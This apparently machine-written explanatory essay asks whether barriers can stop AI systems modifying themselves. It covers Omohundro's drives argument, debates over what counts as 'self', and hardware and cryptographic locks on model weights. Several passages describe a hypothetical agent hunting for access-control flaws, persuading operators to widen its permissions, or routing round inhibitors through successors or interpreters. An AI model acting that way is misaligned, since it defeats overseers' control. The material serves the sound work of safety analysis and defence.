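# Preventing an AI System from Modifying Itself: What the Barriers Involve and Whether They Are Harder to Build than the System

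## The question and where it comes from

In writing about artificial intelligence, self-modification means a change that a system causes, directly or through others, in the parts that determine its own later behaviour. When the change makes the system more capable, it counts as self-improvement. The long-standing worry is that an AI that gains the ability to improve itself will do so, the better version will improve itself again, and the cycle will continue until the result is beyond human control. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the law professor Salib (2024), traces this standard account to a 1965 article by I. J. Good.

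An obvious response is to block the first round of self-modification. A barrier here means anything meant to stop self-modification, and an inhibitor is a barrier inside the system itself, in its goals, knowledge or weights. Can anyone build a barrier that holds, and does that take more work than building the AI system?

The language models that companies deploy today cannot, by default, change their own weights, the numbers that determine how they turn input into output. Nobody had to design a barrier for this, because it follows from how the software runs. Yet since the 2000s some theorists have held that no one could keep a sufficiently capable system from changing itself. Knowing the parts of such a system helps explain how both could be true.

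### Models, weights, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It does this through a long chain of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and the numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large model has billions of weights or more, and they account for nearly all the differences between models of the same design.

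Training sets the weights. They start out random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it as a single number (the loss), and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that number. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

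The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later stages of training apply much the same rule to a different score, such as whether code the model wrote passes its tests.

After training, the developer copies the weights to servers, which run only the forward half of the process. The serving program feeds text into the model, gets probabilities for the next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It doesn't compute the loss or slopes or update the weights, and it never writes to the file that stores them. A model in this condition is called frozen. It can still appear to learn during a conversation because the earlier text remains part of its input, but a new conversation starts from the same weights.

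On its own, a model can only produce text. Engineers therefore surround it with a scaffold, which is ordinary software consisting of instructions, tools, memory files and a loop that calls the model. The loop sends the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. If the model outputs a command, such as one to open a file, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Engineers call the model and scaffold together an agent. Theorists use the word more broadly, for anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and mixing up the two meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

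An engineer at a software company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the company's billing program. The agent reads the code, runs the tests, edits a file and runs the tests again. It then writes what it has learned into a notes file that the scaffold will load at the start of the next session. The weights are stored on the model developer's servers, which the agent can reach only by sending and receiving text. The scaffold runs on a machine inside the company and has access to a command line, a network connection and some of the engineer's passwords.

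This agent cannot change its weights, but it can rewrite the notes file and so change some of its later behaviour. If the engineer has given it broad enough permissions, it can also edit the code of its own scaffold. It may also know how to write a program that trains another model. People disagree about whether any of this counts as modifying "itself", and the view that prevention is easy and the view that it is hopeless rest partly on different readings of that word.

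### Omohundro's argument

The best-known case against barriers comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources.

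The argument starts from a system with a goal. In a talk that Self-Aware Systems (2007) put online, Omohundro explained that such a system considers the actions open to it and takes the one most likely to lead to its goals. The goal can be anything, and his usual example is a robot that only plays chess. It makes no difference to him whether its makers used neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Using words such as "want" here does not imply that the system has an inner life. As Salib notes of his own use of such words, it is enough that a system able to pursue complex plans acts as if it had wants.

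Omohundro also assumes that the system plans, which includes predicting what would happen if its own software or hardware were different, and that large gains are available. He argues that the gains can be large because the system keeps benefiting from a change to itself. A chess program that gives up one day of play to make itself 10 per cent faster recovers the lost day after ten more, and over a thousand days it gains about 99 days of play. Few other actions gain as much. If all these assumptions hold, a system with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself, even if nobody made self-improvement one of its goals.

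Suppose the designers respond by sealing the hardware and giving the system no access to its machine code, the instructions that the processor executes. Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would treat such barriers as further problems to solve on the way to its goal. It might find a way to alter its runtime environment, the layer of software in which it runs. If no software route exists, it has a reason to persuade or trick a human operator into making the change. Each time the designers block one route, the system looks for another, and the result is an arms race. The company with the coding agent, for example, might bar it from the folder that holds its scaffold. An agent that met Omohundro's premises would then look for a flaw in the access controls, or ask the engineer for wider permissions and give a plausible reason.

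The other half of the argument concerns internal restraints. Designers might give the system what Omohundro (2008) called a "revulsion" to changing its own machine code. He granted that for most systems this would be easy to do for any one specific kind of self-improvement. But the system would still gain from improving itself, so it would have a reason to look for ways that don't trigger the revulsion. He listed several. The system could build other systems that are improved versions of itself. It could put better algorithms into external "assistants" and call on them when needed, or hire outsiders to do the work. Or it could write an interpreted layer on top of its machine code. An interpreter is a program that reads instructions as data and carries them out, as a web browser does when it runs the code in a new page. With such a layer, the system could change its behaviour freely without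 changing its machine code.

All these cases go wrong because the designers attached the revulsion to a description of an act (editing this code), while the benefit comes from an effect (computing better). Many acts can usually produce the same effect. This half of the argument is more interesting because it does not require the system to break anything.

Omohundro drew a stronger conclusion in his talk than in his written paper. At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, called it a "hopeless task" to keep AI systems from improving themselves. He compared self-improvement to a force of nature, pointed to an $8 billion human self-improvement industry, and recommended accepting the drive and working on how self-improving systems behave. In the paper, he judged prevention probably not viable and said that there are endless ways around internal restrictions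 unless they are formulated "extremely carefully".

The argument rests on reasoning rather than experiment, and it mostly establishes a motive. The self-improvement industry is further evidence of motive, in humans, but it is weak evidence about whether barriers fail. A system may have every reason to get past a barrier and still be unable to, as when it has a strong motive to read an encrypted file but lacks the key. Omohundro himself later emphasized such limits in an abstract on the site of Self-Aware Systems. It proposed a strategy for developing AI safely that relies on the limits that mathematical proof and cryptographic complexity place even on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In another later paper, he kept self-improvement on the list of drives and described techniques for counteracting the problematic ones.

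The motive is to become more effective at the same goal, so it does not cover every change either. Omohundro expected a system to be very careful about changing its goals because, judged by its current goals, a version with different ones would behave badly for the whole of its future. He therefore predicted that most systems would protect their utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of events a number, higher for what the agent prefers.

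Other writers dispute the premises. The essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* disputes that the required kind of goals arise by default in current AI. It argues that training selects for performance on tasks, and that the resulting systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. If so, the coding agent may work hard on the billing program without having any lasting goal that self-improvement would serve. That leaves open whether the agent would change its own scaffold when doing so is the quickest way to finish its task. Salib accepts the premises about goals and planning but doubts that the gains from self-improvement are worth the risk to the system, because a more capable successor could threaten the original just as it could threaten people.

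### How newcomers put the question

People new to this argument often ask why engineers don't simply leave out the ability to self-modify. In 2010, a reader of LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, asked why not design the architecture so that the program can't rewrite its own code. The reply was that the AI would have too many ways around such a restriction. It could keep its source code fixed and improve its data structures or rules of thumb at run time, or it could create a new and better AI. To prevent all of these, it argued, the designer would have to block the incentive to self-improve, explicitly and at a high conceptual level.

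In another discussion on the site, a reader proposed an AI with fixed code that could improve only by adding to a database of reasoning methods. A filter would admit sound methods and reject unsound ones, such as "set the probability of this statement to 0", much as a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. One commenter objected that human-like learning requires a system to write code that it will later think with, so the filter would have to judge how each piece of code interacts with all the rest. Another pointed out that a program that can make arbitrary calculations can simulate a different program and act on its output. The proposer compared this to a web page that simulates a new browser inside itself, and said the person at the computer would notice that the browser was fake. Someone replied that people fall for phishing all the time.

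A related puzzle opened the September 2013 thread *Why should an AI have to self-modify in order to be super-intelligent?* The first answer was that it doesn't have to, but that self-modification is the easiest way to get there and so probably the one somebody will take first. The questioner then distinguished writing code from replacing parts of oneself with that code, and proposed to remove only the second ability. In this design, a decision routine picks from a list of options, none of which involves changing the AI's code. One commenter answered that an AI that can't modify its own code can write a new AI that can. Another wrote, "Unpack the word 'itself.'" The questioner conceded that an AI at large could upload new code to another computer and that this would amount to self-modification, but assumed that people would make the AI safe before releasing it.

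The two sides were picturing different machines. The proposal seems sound for a program that chooses from a short list of options its designers have checked. But the coding agent can choose any command it can type, and nobody has checked all of those commands.

### What "prevent" and "harder" can mean

Preventing self-modification can mean three things, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one. A system that *cannot* modify itself lacks the means, whatever its goals. The coding agent, for example, cannot modify the weights on the developer's servers as long as those servers are secure. A system that *does not want to* modify itself has the means but no inclination to use them. A system that is *not allowed to* modify itself has the means, and perhaps the inclination, but faces a rule. For example, the company's policy forbids the agent to edit its scaffold, and a monitoring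 program looks for violations. Without enforcement, such a rule works only on a system that is disposed to obey it, while perfect enforcement would leave the system unable to modify itself.

Omohundro's remarks about locks concern "cannot" and "not allowed to". His remarks about revulsion concern one version of "does not want to", in which designers add an aversion to a system that still has every other reason to improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to that picture in the essay *Ghosts in the Machine*. Readers had told him that an AI able to edit its source code would delete any constraints. He asked where such a decision would come from, if not from the code as its programmers first wrote it. In his view, the machine itself should be the conscience, rather than a selfish machine with a conscience added. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function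 in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) also focuses on what the agent wants. It holds that any agent that is part of the world it acts on, and has versatile means of acting, will in principle be able to modify itself, and it analyses formally whether the agent will want to.

"Harder" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a barrier takes more researchers, computing power and years to build than the system did, or that it is harder to be certain the barrier works. A team can finish a barrier in an afternoon and have no idea whether it will hold. A coding agent that fails at one task in twenty is still a good product, but the same failure rate makes a barrier nearly worthless against a system that keeps trying, because the chance that the barrier survives fifty independent attempts is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent.

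In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that worked on keeping an AI's goals stable under self-modification, guessed that the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was a massive patchwork of machine learning and narrower algorithms. The speaker said that someone who had thought about safety from the beginning would build a very different architecture. If that guess is right, the system that takes the least work to build may be among the hardest to give guarantees about.

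Finally, a barrier can be hard in the sense that it makes the system less capable. One objection on LessWrong was that an AI that cannot improve itself would fall behind those that can, and that its safety would then matter little. The software company faces a smaller version of this problem. In under a minute, the engineer can revoke the coding agent's permission to write files, which stops it from editing its notes and its scaffold but also from fixing the billing program.

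## Deciding what counts as the system modifying itself

A barrier that stops the coding agent from modifying itself but lets it go on fixing the billing program requires a definition of self-modification. Somebody has to specify which changes the barrier must stop, in terms that a program or a human reviewer can apply, and how hard the barrier is to build depends a great deal on that definition. Revoking the agent's permission to write files avoids the need for a definition, because it stops every kind of writing.

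### The layers of the coding agent

Deciding what counts as self-modification used to be simpler. Early language models held nearly all of a system's abilities in the weights, so improving the system mostly meant changing or replacing the model, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) recounts. Even correcting one fact, such as who leads a country, required retraining or a delicate edit that could damage other abilities. Developers have since moved much of what an agent knows and can do into the scaffold, and *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) treats all of it as an editable part of the agent.

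For the weights, the forbidden change is easy to define. The agent must not write to the file that stores them or start a training run that does. This ban doesn't affect the software company, whose agent can't reach the file anyway, but it might affect the model's developer. If the developer trains the next version partly on records of the agent's past work, the agent has helped change its own weights, and a strict reading of the ban would prohibit an ordinary update.

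An agent would change its own behaviour without changing its weights if it altered how the serving program (the inference code) picks the next fragment of text, or removed a filter from that program. Here too, a ban disadvantages only the developer, which could no longer ask the agent to make the program faster.

A ban on self-modification blocks more useful work when it covers the instructions, the standing text that the scaffold loads at the start of every session. The agent must not delete the line that requires it to run the tests, but engineers often keep the instructions in the project folder and ask the agent to update them. The agent may also write instructions for helper copies of itself when it splits up a large job, and a carelessly worded ban would stop that too.

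A harmless memory entry can look like a forbidden one. "The billing tests take nine minutes" is a fact about the project, but adding "so skip them for small edits" turns it into a new rule for the agent's behaviour. Even without the rule, the fact may lead the agent to skip the tests for small edits. *Layered Mutability* (2026), which sorts the changeable parts of an agent by how easily people can observe them, makes the general point that a reviewer can read a stored memory without knowing how strongly it will influence later decisions.

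A tool is any program that the scaffold lets the model call. An agent that writes a script and registers it as a tool, or widens its own permissions, has changed what it can do later. But the agent also routinely writes scripts and installs software that the billing program needs as part of its job.

The remaining case is a successor, a system that will take over the agent's work. A billing company could ban its agent from designing or training one and lose little. A ban on all machine-learning work is easier to enforce, but it would also stop the agent from building a small model that flags suspicious invoices, and at an AI developer it would rule out much of the agent's job.

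Blocking self-modification at one of these layers may only move it to another. *Harness as a Language* (2026) found that behaviours people usually build into a scaffold, such as memory and self-improvement, can come from prompting alone once the loop around the model is expressive enough. An agent with a command line but no official notes file can create a file and read it later.

### Why code and data don't separate

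A rule that forbids changes to code but allows changes to data fails because whether something works as code depends on what reads it.

Turing (1950) dealt with a version of this puzzle in the paper that introduced his imitation game. He asked how a machine that learns can change its rules of operation if those rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules of operation stay the same, and that learning changes rules of "a rather less pretentious kind", which hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal laws under it without amending it.

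A very small program shows the mechanism. It answers customers' queries in four steps:

1. Read the next word.
2. Find that word in the left column of the table.
3. Do what the right column says.
4. Go back to step 1.

The table is in memory and starts like this:

| Word | Action |
|---|---|
| invoice | Print "copy sent" |
| refund | Print "ask a manager" |
| set | Read two more words, and make printing the second one the action for the first |

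A customer types "refund" and the program prints "ask a manager". Then somebody types "set refund approved". The program finds the third row of its table, reads the two extra words and overwrites the second row so that it now prints "approved". The next customer who types "refund" gets a refund. The program's four steps haven't changed, so an auditor who compared copies of the program from before and after would find no difference. Processors can refuse to execute memory that is marked as data, but that doesn't prevent this change, because the processor only ever executes the four steps.

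The company could lock the table too, but then nobody could update the program for a new product without reinstalling it. And if one of the locked rows made the program carry out whatever steps the rest of the message contained, the message would determine what the program does, as the table did before. A language model is similar to such a row, because its developers train it to follow instructions that arrive as text.

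*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in principle, a single transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, can compute anything a computer can if given the right prompt, with its size and weights fixed. The prompt encodes a program for a simple imaginary machine with two tapes and seven kinds of instruction, such as moving along a tape, writing a 0 or a 1, and jumping to another instruction. The model runs the program by writing out each step as text and using that record to keep track of its place. The proof shows what the design allows, but Qiu and colleagues constructed their transformer for the purpose and assumed exact arithmetic, so the result is little evidence of what a trained model will do with an ordinary prompt.

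*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory that it could read and write. Given a specific set of prompts, the model exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, without any change to its weights. Without the memory, a deterministic model that reads a bounded amount of text is only a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. That is a reason to count the coding agent's notes file as part of the system, even though it looks like mere data.

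A program's bytes can also change while its behaviour stays the same. Self-modifying code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as programs that alter their own instructions while they run, has a long history. Programmers use it to hide how their software works from people who want to copy it, and virus writers use it to escape detection. Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that none of these techniques is meant to alter the underlying algorithm. A rule about bytes would flag all of this rewriting but miss the new refund policy.

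### Text that acts like a change of weights

The line between weights and text is less firm than it looks. A frozen model's weights don't change when it reads, but in 2025 researchers at Google showed that, for each fragment a model processes, text in the prompt has exactly the same effect as a particular change to the weights.

A transformer handles text in fragments called tokens and represents each as a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer first mixes information from the surrounding text into the current token's vector. A small network then multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, W, and processes it further.

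Let a be the vector that leaves the attention layer when a certain passage is missing from the prompt, and a + δ the vector when the passage is there. With the passage, the network computes W(a + δ). Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked what change to W would give the same result without it, and found

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. To check the formula, multiply ΔW by a. The product aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels, which leaves Wδ, and therefore

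(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ)

The rest of the block receives the same numbers as before, so its output is the same too. In the paper's notation, where T is the block, x the current token, C the full prompt and Y the passage that someone removes from it, the identity reads

T_W(C, x) = T_{W + ΔW}(C∖Y, x)

The change has rank one, so every row of ΔW is a multiple of a single row. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, describing such a change takes about 8,000 numbers, whereas an arbitrary change would take 16 million.

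One can do the calculation by hand in two dimensions. Let W be the identity matrix, with rows (1,0) and (0,1), which leaves every vector unchanged. Without the passage, the attention layer gives a = (1,0), and the passage shifts this by δ = (0,1). Then Wδ is (0,1) and ‖a‖² is 1, so ΔW is the matrix with rows (0,0) and (1,0). The sum W + ΔW has rows (1,0) and (1,1), and it turns (1,0) into (1,1). The original matrix also produces (1,1) when the passage is present, because its input is then (1,0) + (0,1).

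If another token's vector without the passage is (0,1), the altered matrix leaves it at (0,1), just as the original did. If the passage would have shifted this token as well, the formula gives a different ΔW for it. So the equivalent change depends on the token, and the model behaves as if its weights were slightly different at every step.

The derivation requires a to be nonzero. Its simple form covers a single block without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Dherin and colleagues extend it to stacks of blocks with skip connections, where the passage also corresponds to a change in a separate vector of weights. Many other matrices would produce the same output, but theirs is the smallest that gives the rest of the network identical input. When they ran both computations on a ten-layer transformer trained on small regression problems, the results differed by about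 one millionth.

Other papers have extended the result to models closer to the ones people use. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every position in the text and to a more accurate form of skip connection. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers the designs of several current open models and includes a test on Google's Gemma 3. The researchers asked the model for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the request and changed the weights instead. The altered model gave the possible next tokens nearly the same scores as the original model had given them with the request, but the researchers had to recompute the weight change for each token.

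Dherin and colleagues call the change "implicit" because no computer ever carries it out. The identity also holds for a network with random weights and for prompts that teach the model nothing, so by itself it can't show that reading is a kind of learning. Their separate evidence for that comes from regression problems, where the implicit changes resembled those of ordinary training. But the identity does rule out defining self-modification by its effect. If the definition included anything equivalent to a change of weights, a ban on self-modification would stop the agent from reading the billing code.

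The more useful difference is how long the change lasts. The implicit change disappears when the passage leaves the prompt, while an edit to the weights file stays. A notes file blurs this difference because the same passage returns to the prompt at the start of every session. Dherin and colleagues also computed a single fixed change that approximates a passage's effect on any token, and in a one-layer model it worked on tokens they had not used to compute it. A passage can therefore be turned into a lasting edit, at least in a very small model. There is still a reason to treat weights separately. *Layered Mutability* explains that editing them changes what interprets the instruction, whereas new text changes the instruction itself.

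### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Drexler

One can also ask which changes would make an AI harder to control, whatever their mechanism. Yudkowsky did so in *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on Arbital, a site for technical explanations. The phrase describes a powerful AI that is built from algorithms people understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its advantage might come from running on a very large computing cluster, while people continuously monitor what it is doing and which problems it is trying to solve. Yudkowsky thought this would make several safety problems much simpler, including keeping a system's goals stable as it reasons about itself. Such an AI would lack whatever capability self-improvement would have added, and he did not know whether it could be the first to reach a decisive level of capability.

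Intending to build such a system would not be enough, he added. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they made calculators because they were dissatisfied with how they did arithmetic. An AI that would prefer to think differently might do something similar, and even constant supervision might miss some cases. The coding agent makes a small calculator whenever it writes a script to add up a column of invoices. One script hardly counts as self-modification, but a growing library of scripts that does most of the agent's reasoning is harder to classify.

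The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that he saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems designing AI. He argued that researchers already use powerful software to build AI, that this software will improve, and that at some point human involvement will no longer help. If people can control one year's AI systems, letting those systems help design the next year's does not make control much harder. If a system designs new ones against its makers' wishes, they have already lost control of it. Christiano thought the distinction would matter only on an extreme view of how fast AI takes off, where one project's failure could turn into a catastrophe.

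Yudkowsky answered that these were the scenarios that worried him. He expected AI that is good at designing AI to be no help at all with controlling it. He gave the example of Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that managed some self-improvement while Lenat handled every question of control. He conceded that one can describe a neural network in training as "improving itself", but wrote that this doesn't change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. His distinction therefore depends on whether people still understand the system. Christiano was not persuaded. He granted that many rounds of AI design, with each failure carried into the next, would make control materially harder, but he considered this a difference of degree.

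Christiano seems to be right on the technical point, and other work supports him. Yudkowsky himself, in *Tiling agents theory* (2016), defines the theory as being about self-modifying agents that build successors very similar to themselves. *Seeking collaborators*, a project proposal in the same field, starts with one agent deliberately modifying another, then treats self-modification as the case where the two are the same agent at different times.

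His claim that the makers have already lost is a less convincing reason to drop the distinction. People want a barrier because they are unsure whether they control the system, and they want to keep any failure of control small. Yudkowsky's test also has problems. No program can check whether people still understand an algorithm, and the test suits neural networks badly because people understand the training procedure well but the resulting weights poorly.

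In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone needs self-modification. Developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the system that does the building need not change. In many practical applications, Drexler expects a different arrangement to work better: a developer collects data from many running copies, a central service uses the data to produce an upgraded version, and the developer tests that version before deploying it. His table comparing organisms with AI systems lists self-modification as necessary for organisms and optional for AI. He would find the term "self-modification" natural where new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to regard the process as internal to the system.

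If Drexler is right, a ban on self-modification in this sense sacrifices little, but it is also weak, because the improvement happens in the development service, where the ban doesn't apply. He expected automated research to lead to recursive improvement of AI technology without any agent rewriting itself. Yampolskiy uses the term "indirect recursive improvement" for one version of this, in which human scientists and AI programs improve the software together. In such cases, whether a person has to approve each upgrade matters more than which system's code changed.

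### An agent without a clear edge

All these positions assume that someone can say where the agent ends and its environment begins. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, needed that assumption for a theorem, so they gave their theoretical agent special actions for changing itself, separate from its actions in the world. They acknowledged that real agents are embedded, meaning that they are part of the world they act on, and that no clear conceptual boundary separates such agents from their environment. They concluded that it is not formally clear what self-modification would be in that case, and that it may not even be definable. The indirect routes to self-modification they list include manipulating the human controller, influencing the development of a future AI and exploiting bugs.

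A system can also influence its own later behavior through ordinary, harmless work. While fixing the billing program, the coding agent leaves the comment "Rounding is deliberate here, do not change" in the code. A month later it opens the same file, reads the comment and leaves the rounding alone. The comment has affected the agent just as an entry in the notes file would have, but it is part of the company's product, and any good programmer would have written it.

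Perrier (2026) observes in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that whenever a system modifies itself, the part making the changes has to stay fixed while it works. With ordinary software, people decide from outside what counts as the same system, using version records and release procedures. This stops working once the system can edit the tests and records people use to recognise it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experimental design that goes partway towards this, since even the agent's procedure for modifying itself can be edited. In 2015, Yampolskiy asked what "self" refers to if most of the source code changes from one generation to the next, and suggested talking about source-code improvement instead.

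Perrier's interest is philosophical, but a practical approach follows from it. A company that can't discover the agent's boundary can set one by listing what must stay fixed, such as the weights, the permissions and the tests that every new version has to pass. It keeps the list where the agent can't edit it.

### A narrow, a middle and a broad definition

On a narrow definition, a system modifies itself when it causes a change in its stored weights or inference code. Anyone with a trusted copy of both can check for such a change by comparing files. Under this definition, a system can rewrite its notes and scaffold, add tools and train other models without modifying itself. Most of the workarounds on Omohundro's list, including external assistants and an interpreted layer on top of fixed machine code, would not count as self-modification either.

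A middle definition adds whatever the scaffold will load or call in later sessions, namely the instructions, memory, tools and permissions. It applies whether the agent makes the change itself or gets someone else to make it. The agent can still read anything during a session, repair the billing program and build models for other purposes, but it can keep its own notes only if a person approves each entry.

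The broad definition also covers successors and anything else through which the agent shapes its own later behaviour or theirs. It covers the comment about rounding and, taken literally, nearly every bug fix, because the agent will read the repaired code the next time it opens the file. To be usable, the definition needs a threshold based on the size of the effect or on what the agent was trying to achieve, and someone has to judge both.

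| What the agent does | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a manual during a session | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Leaves itself a comment in the billing program | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Writes training code for its successor | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Adds a rule to its notes file | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Persuades the engineer to widen its permissions | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
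| Changes its own weights | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the narrow definition lets a program do all the checking. A company that wants a useful agent and more protection than the narrow definition gives will probably choose something close to the middle definition and have an engineer approve changes to notes and tools. *Layered Mutability* rates changes to an agent's written account of itself as easy to observe, because people can compare versions and reverse an edit. It rates changes to memory as harder to observe. The engineer can see that the agent has added a line about nine-minute tests, but still has to guess what the agent will do because of it.

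## Locking the weights and the code

The narrow definition requires locking only the stored weights and the inference code. Engineers could do this long before language models existed, because banks, phone makers and games console companies also want software that nobody can alter without permission.

For the coding agent, the machine to lock is one of the model developer's servers. It holds the weights file, the inference program that reads it, and the operating system the program runs on.

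### Stopping a write

The simplest lock is read-only storage. An engineer sets the operating system to attach the disk with the weights as read-only, so no ordinary program on the server can change the file. Anyone with administrator's rights can reverse this setting with one command. A physical write-protect switch protects the file even then, provided it really cuts off writing and doesn't just signal the disk's own software to stop. Neither method protects the copy used to run the model. The inference program loads that copy into the memory of graphics processors, so it needs to be able to write to that memory.

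The processor also restricts how programs use memory. It consults a table that lists, for each small stretch of memory (a page), whether a program may read it, write to it or execute it as instructions. Under a rule known as "write or execute, but not both", no page can be writable and executable at the same time. If a flaw in the inference program lets a customer's text spill into memory where it doesn't belong, the text lands in a writable page, so the processor won't execute it. The text also can't overwrite the program's instructions, because their pages aren't writable.

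The rule guarantees that nobody can slip new machine instructions into a running program. It assumes the program never needs to generate instructions as it runs, but some inference software does this to tune itself to the hardware. The rule also doesn't cover interpreters, such as the small program whose refund policy anyone could change by typing a message. The processor only reads weights as data, so they need a variant of the rule in which the engineer makes their memory pages read-only as soon as loading ends.

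Privilege levels determine who can change these settings. A processor in privileged mode carries out any instruction, including those that edit the page table or control the disk directly. If a program tries to do either in unprivileged mode, the processor passes control to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The inference program runs unprivileged and can only send requests to the kernel, so it can't lift its own restrictions. This holds as long as nobody has started the program with administrator's rights and the kernel has no exploitable bugs. Common kernels have millions of lines of code and regularly need security fixes, and a system of the kind Omohundro described would look for bugs it could exploit. Researchers have proved some much smaller kernels correct, but the proofs took a lot of work.

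The model doesn't run at any privilege level, and only the programs that act on its text can send requests to the kernel. The weights are at greater risk if the developer uses the model for its own engineering work and gives it a command line on the machines that store them.

### Checking what a machine runs

Other tools reveal a change after it has happened. They rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash, typically 256 bits long. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. To sign a file, its publisher combines the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to produce one.

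A server that accepts only signed software checks each program's signature before running it. A valid signature guarantees that the holder of the private key approved exactly these bytes, as long as the key hasn't leaked and the server's copies of the public key and the checking program are genuine.

But then something has to check the checking program. Start-up measurement ends this regress at a piece of code that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. When the server powers on, this code hashes the next program in the starting sequence, records the hash and only then runs the program, which does the same for the one after it. The record goes into a register in a security chip. Software can't set the register to a value of its choice and can only extend it:

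new value = hash of (old value, hash of the next program)

Assuming the first piece of code is sound, the register ends at the expected value only if every program in the sequence was the expected one. Measurement doesn't stop altered code from running, though. A server with an altered kernel starts normally, but its register holds a different value.

In remote attestation, a second machine, the verifier, checks the register's value. It sends the server a fresh random number, which the security chip signs together with the value, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old answer. The verifier then compares the value with the one it expects. If everything matches, it can release something the server needs, such as the key that decrypts the weights file. A server that started altered software doesn't get the key, so it can't decrypt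 the weights.

Here the developer relies on the chip maker's assurance that the signing key sits in a genuine chip, and assumes that nobody has extracted the key. The developer also assumes that the software now running is the same software that started. If an intruder takes over the inference program an hour later, the register doesn't change.

### One model file, from release to use

Suppose the developer has trained a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, which makes a file of 140 gigabytes. A release engineer hashes the file and records the hash in a short document called the manifest, along with the hash of the inference program that is allowed to load the weights. Two engineers approve the release, and an offline device signs the manifest.

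When the server loads the model, it checks the signature and then hashes the weights as it reads them into memory. At 2 gigabytes per second, this takes 70 seconds. If the hash doesn't match the manifest, loading stops. The server has to hash the same bytes it will use, because if it hashed the file on disk and then reopened it to load the weights, somebody could swap the file in between.

A single hash is awkward for checks during use, because checking any part of the weights means reading all of them. The engineer can instead divide the weights into 35,000 blocks of 4 megabytes and hash each block. She then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, which she puts in the manifest. To check a block, a program hashes it, combines the result with at most 16 stored hashes to recompute the final hash, and compares that with the one in the manifest.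 At 100 blocks a second, it checks the whole model in just under six minutes.

The checker will detect any change that lasts longer than one full pass. If somebody alters a single block and restores it ten seconds later, a checker that reads the blocks in random order has about a 3 per cent chance of detecting the change. The checker has to run at a higher privilege level than the inference program, or on a separate processor. Otherwise, whatever altered the weights could alter the checker too. The manifest also has to describe the weights as they are stored in memory, because serving software often rounds or rearranges them during loading.

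The scheme involves several keys:

| Key | Who or what holds it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Private release key | An offline device that two engineers unlock together | Approving new weights or inference code |
| Public release key | Every server, where start-up measurement covers it | Checking an approval |
| Attestation key | The security chip in each server | Confirming which software the server started |
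| Manufacturer's key | The chip maker | Certifying that an attestation key is in a genuine chip |
| Decryption key for the weights | The verifier | Giving a server a usable model |

The model must not be able to use the private release key, even indirectly. If the developer lets a coding agent run the release process and sign the result, the system can modify itself, and the altered file will have a valid signature and pass every check.

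### Weights fixed in the chip

All these locks protect weights that some circuit could still overwrite. In February 2026, the Toronto start-up Taalas announced a chip, the HC1, that has no such circuit for its main weights. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that the chip holds an 8-billion-parameter model in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes during production. To install another model, Taalas has to change two of the chip's metal layers and have new chips made, which takes about two months. Software cannot change these weights, unlike weights trained to resist change.

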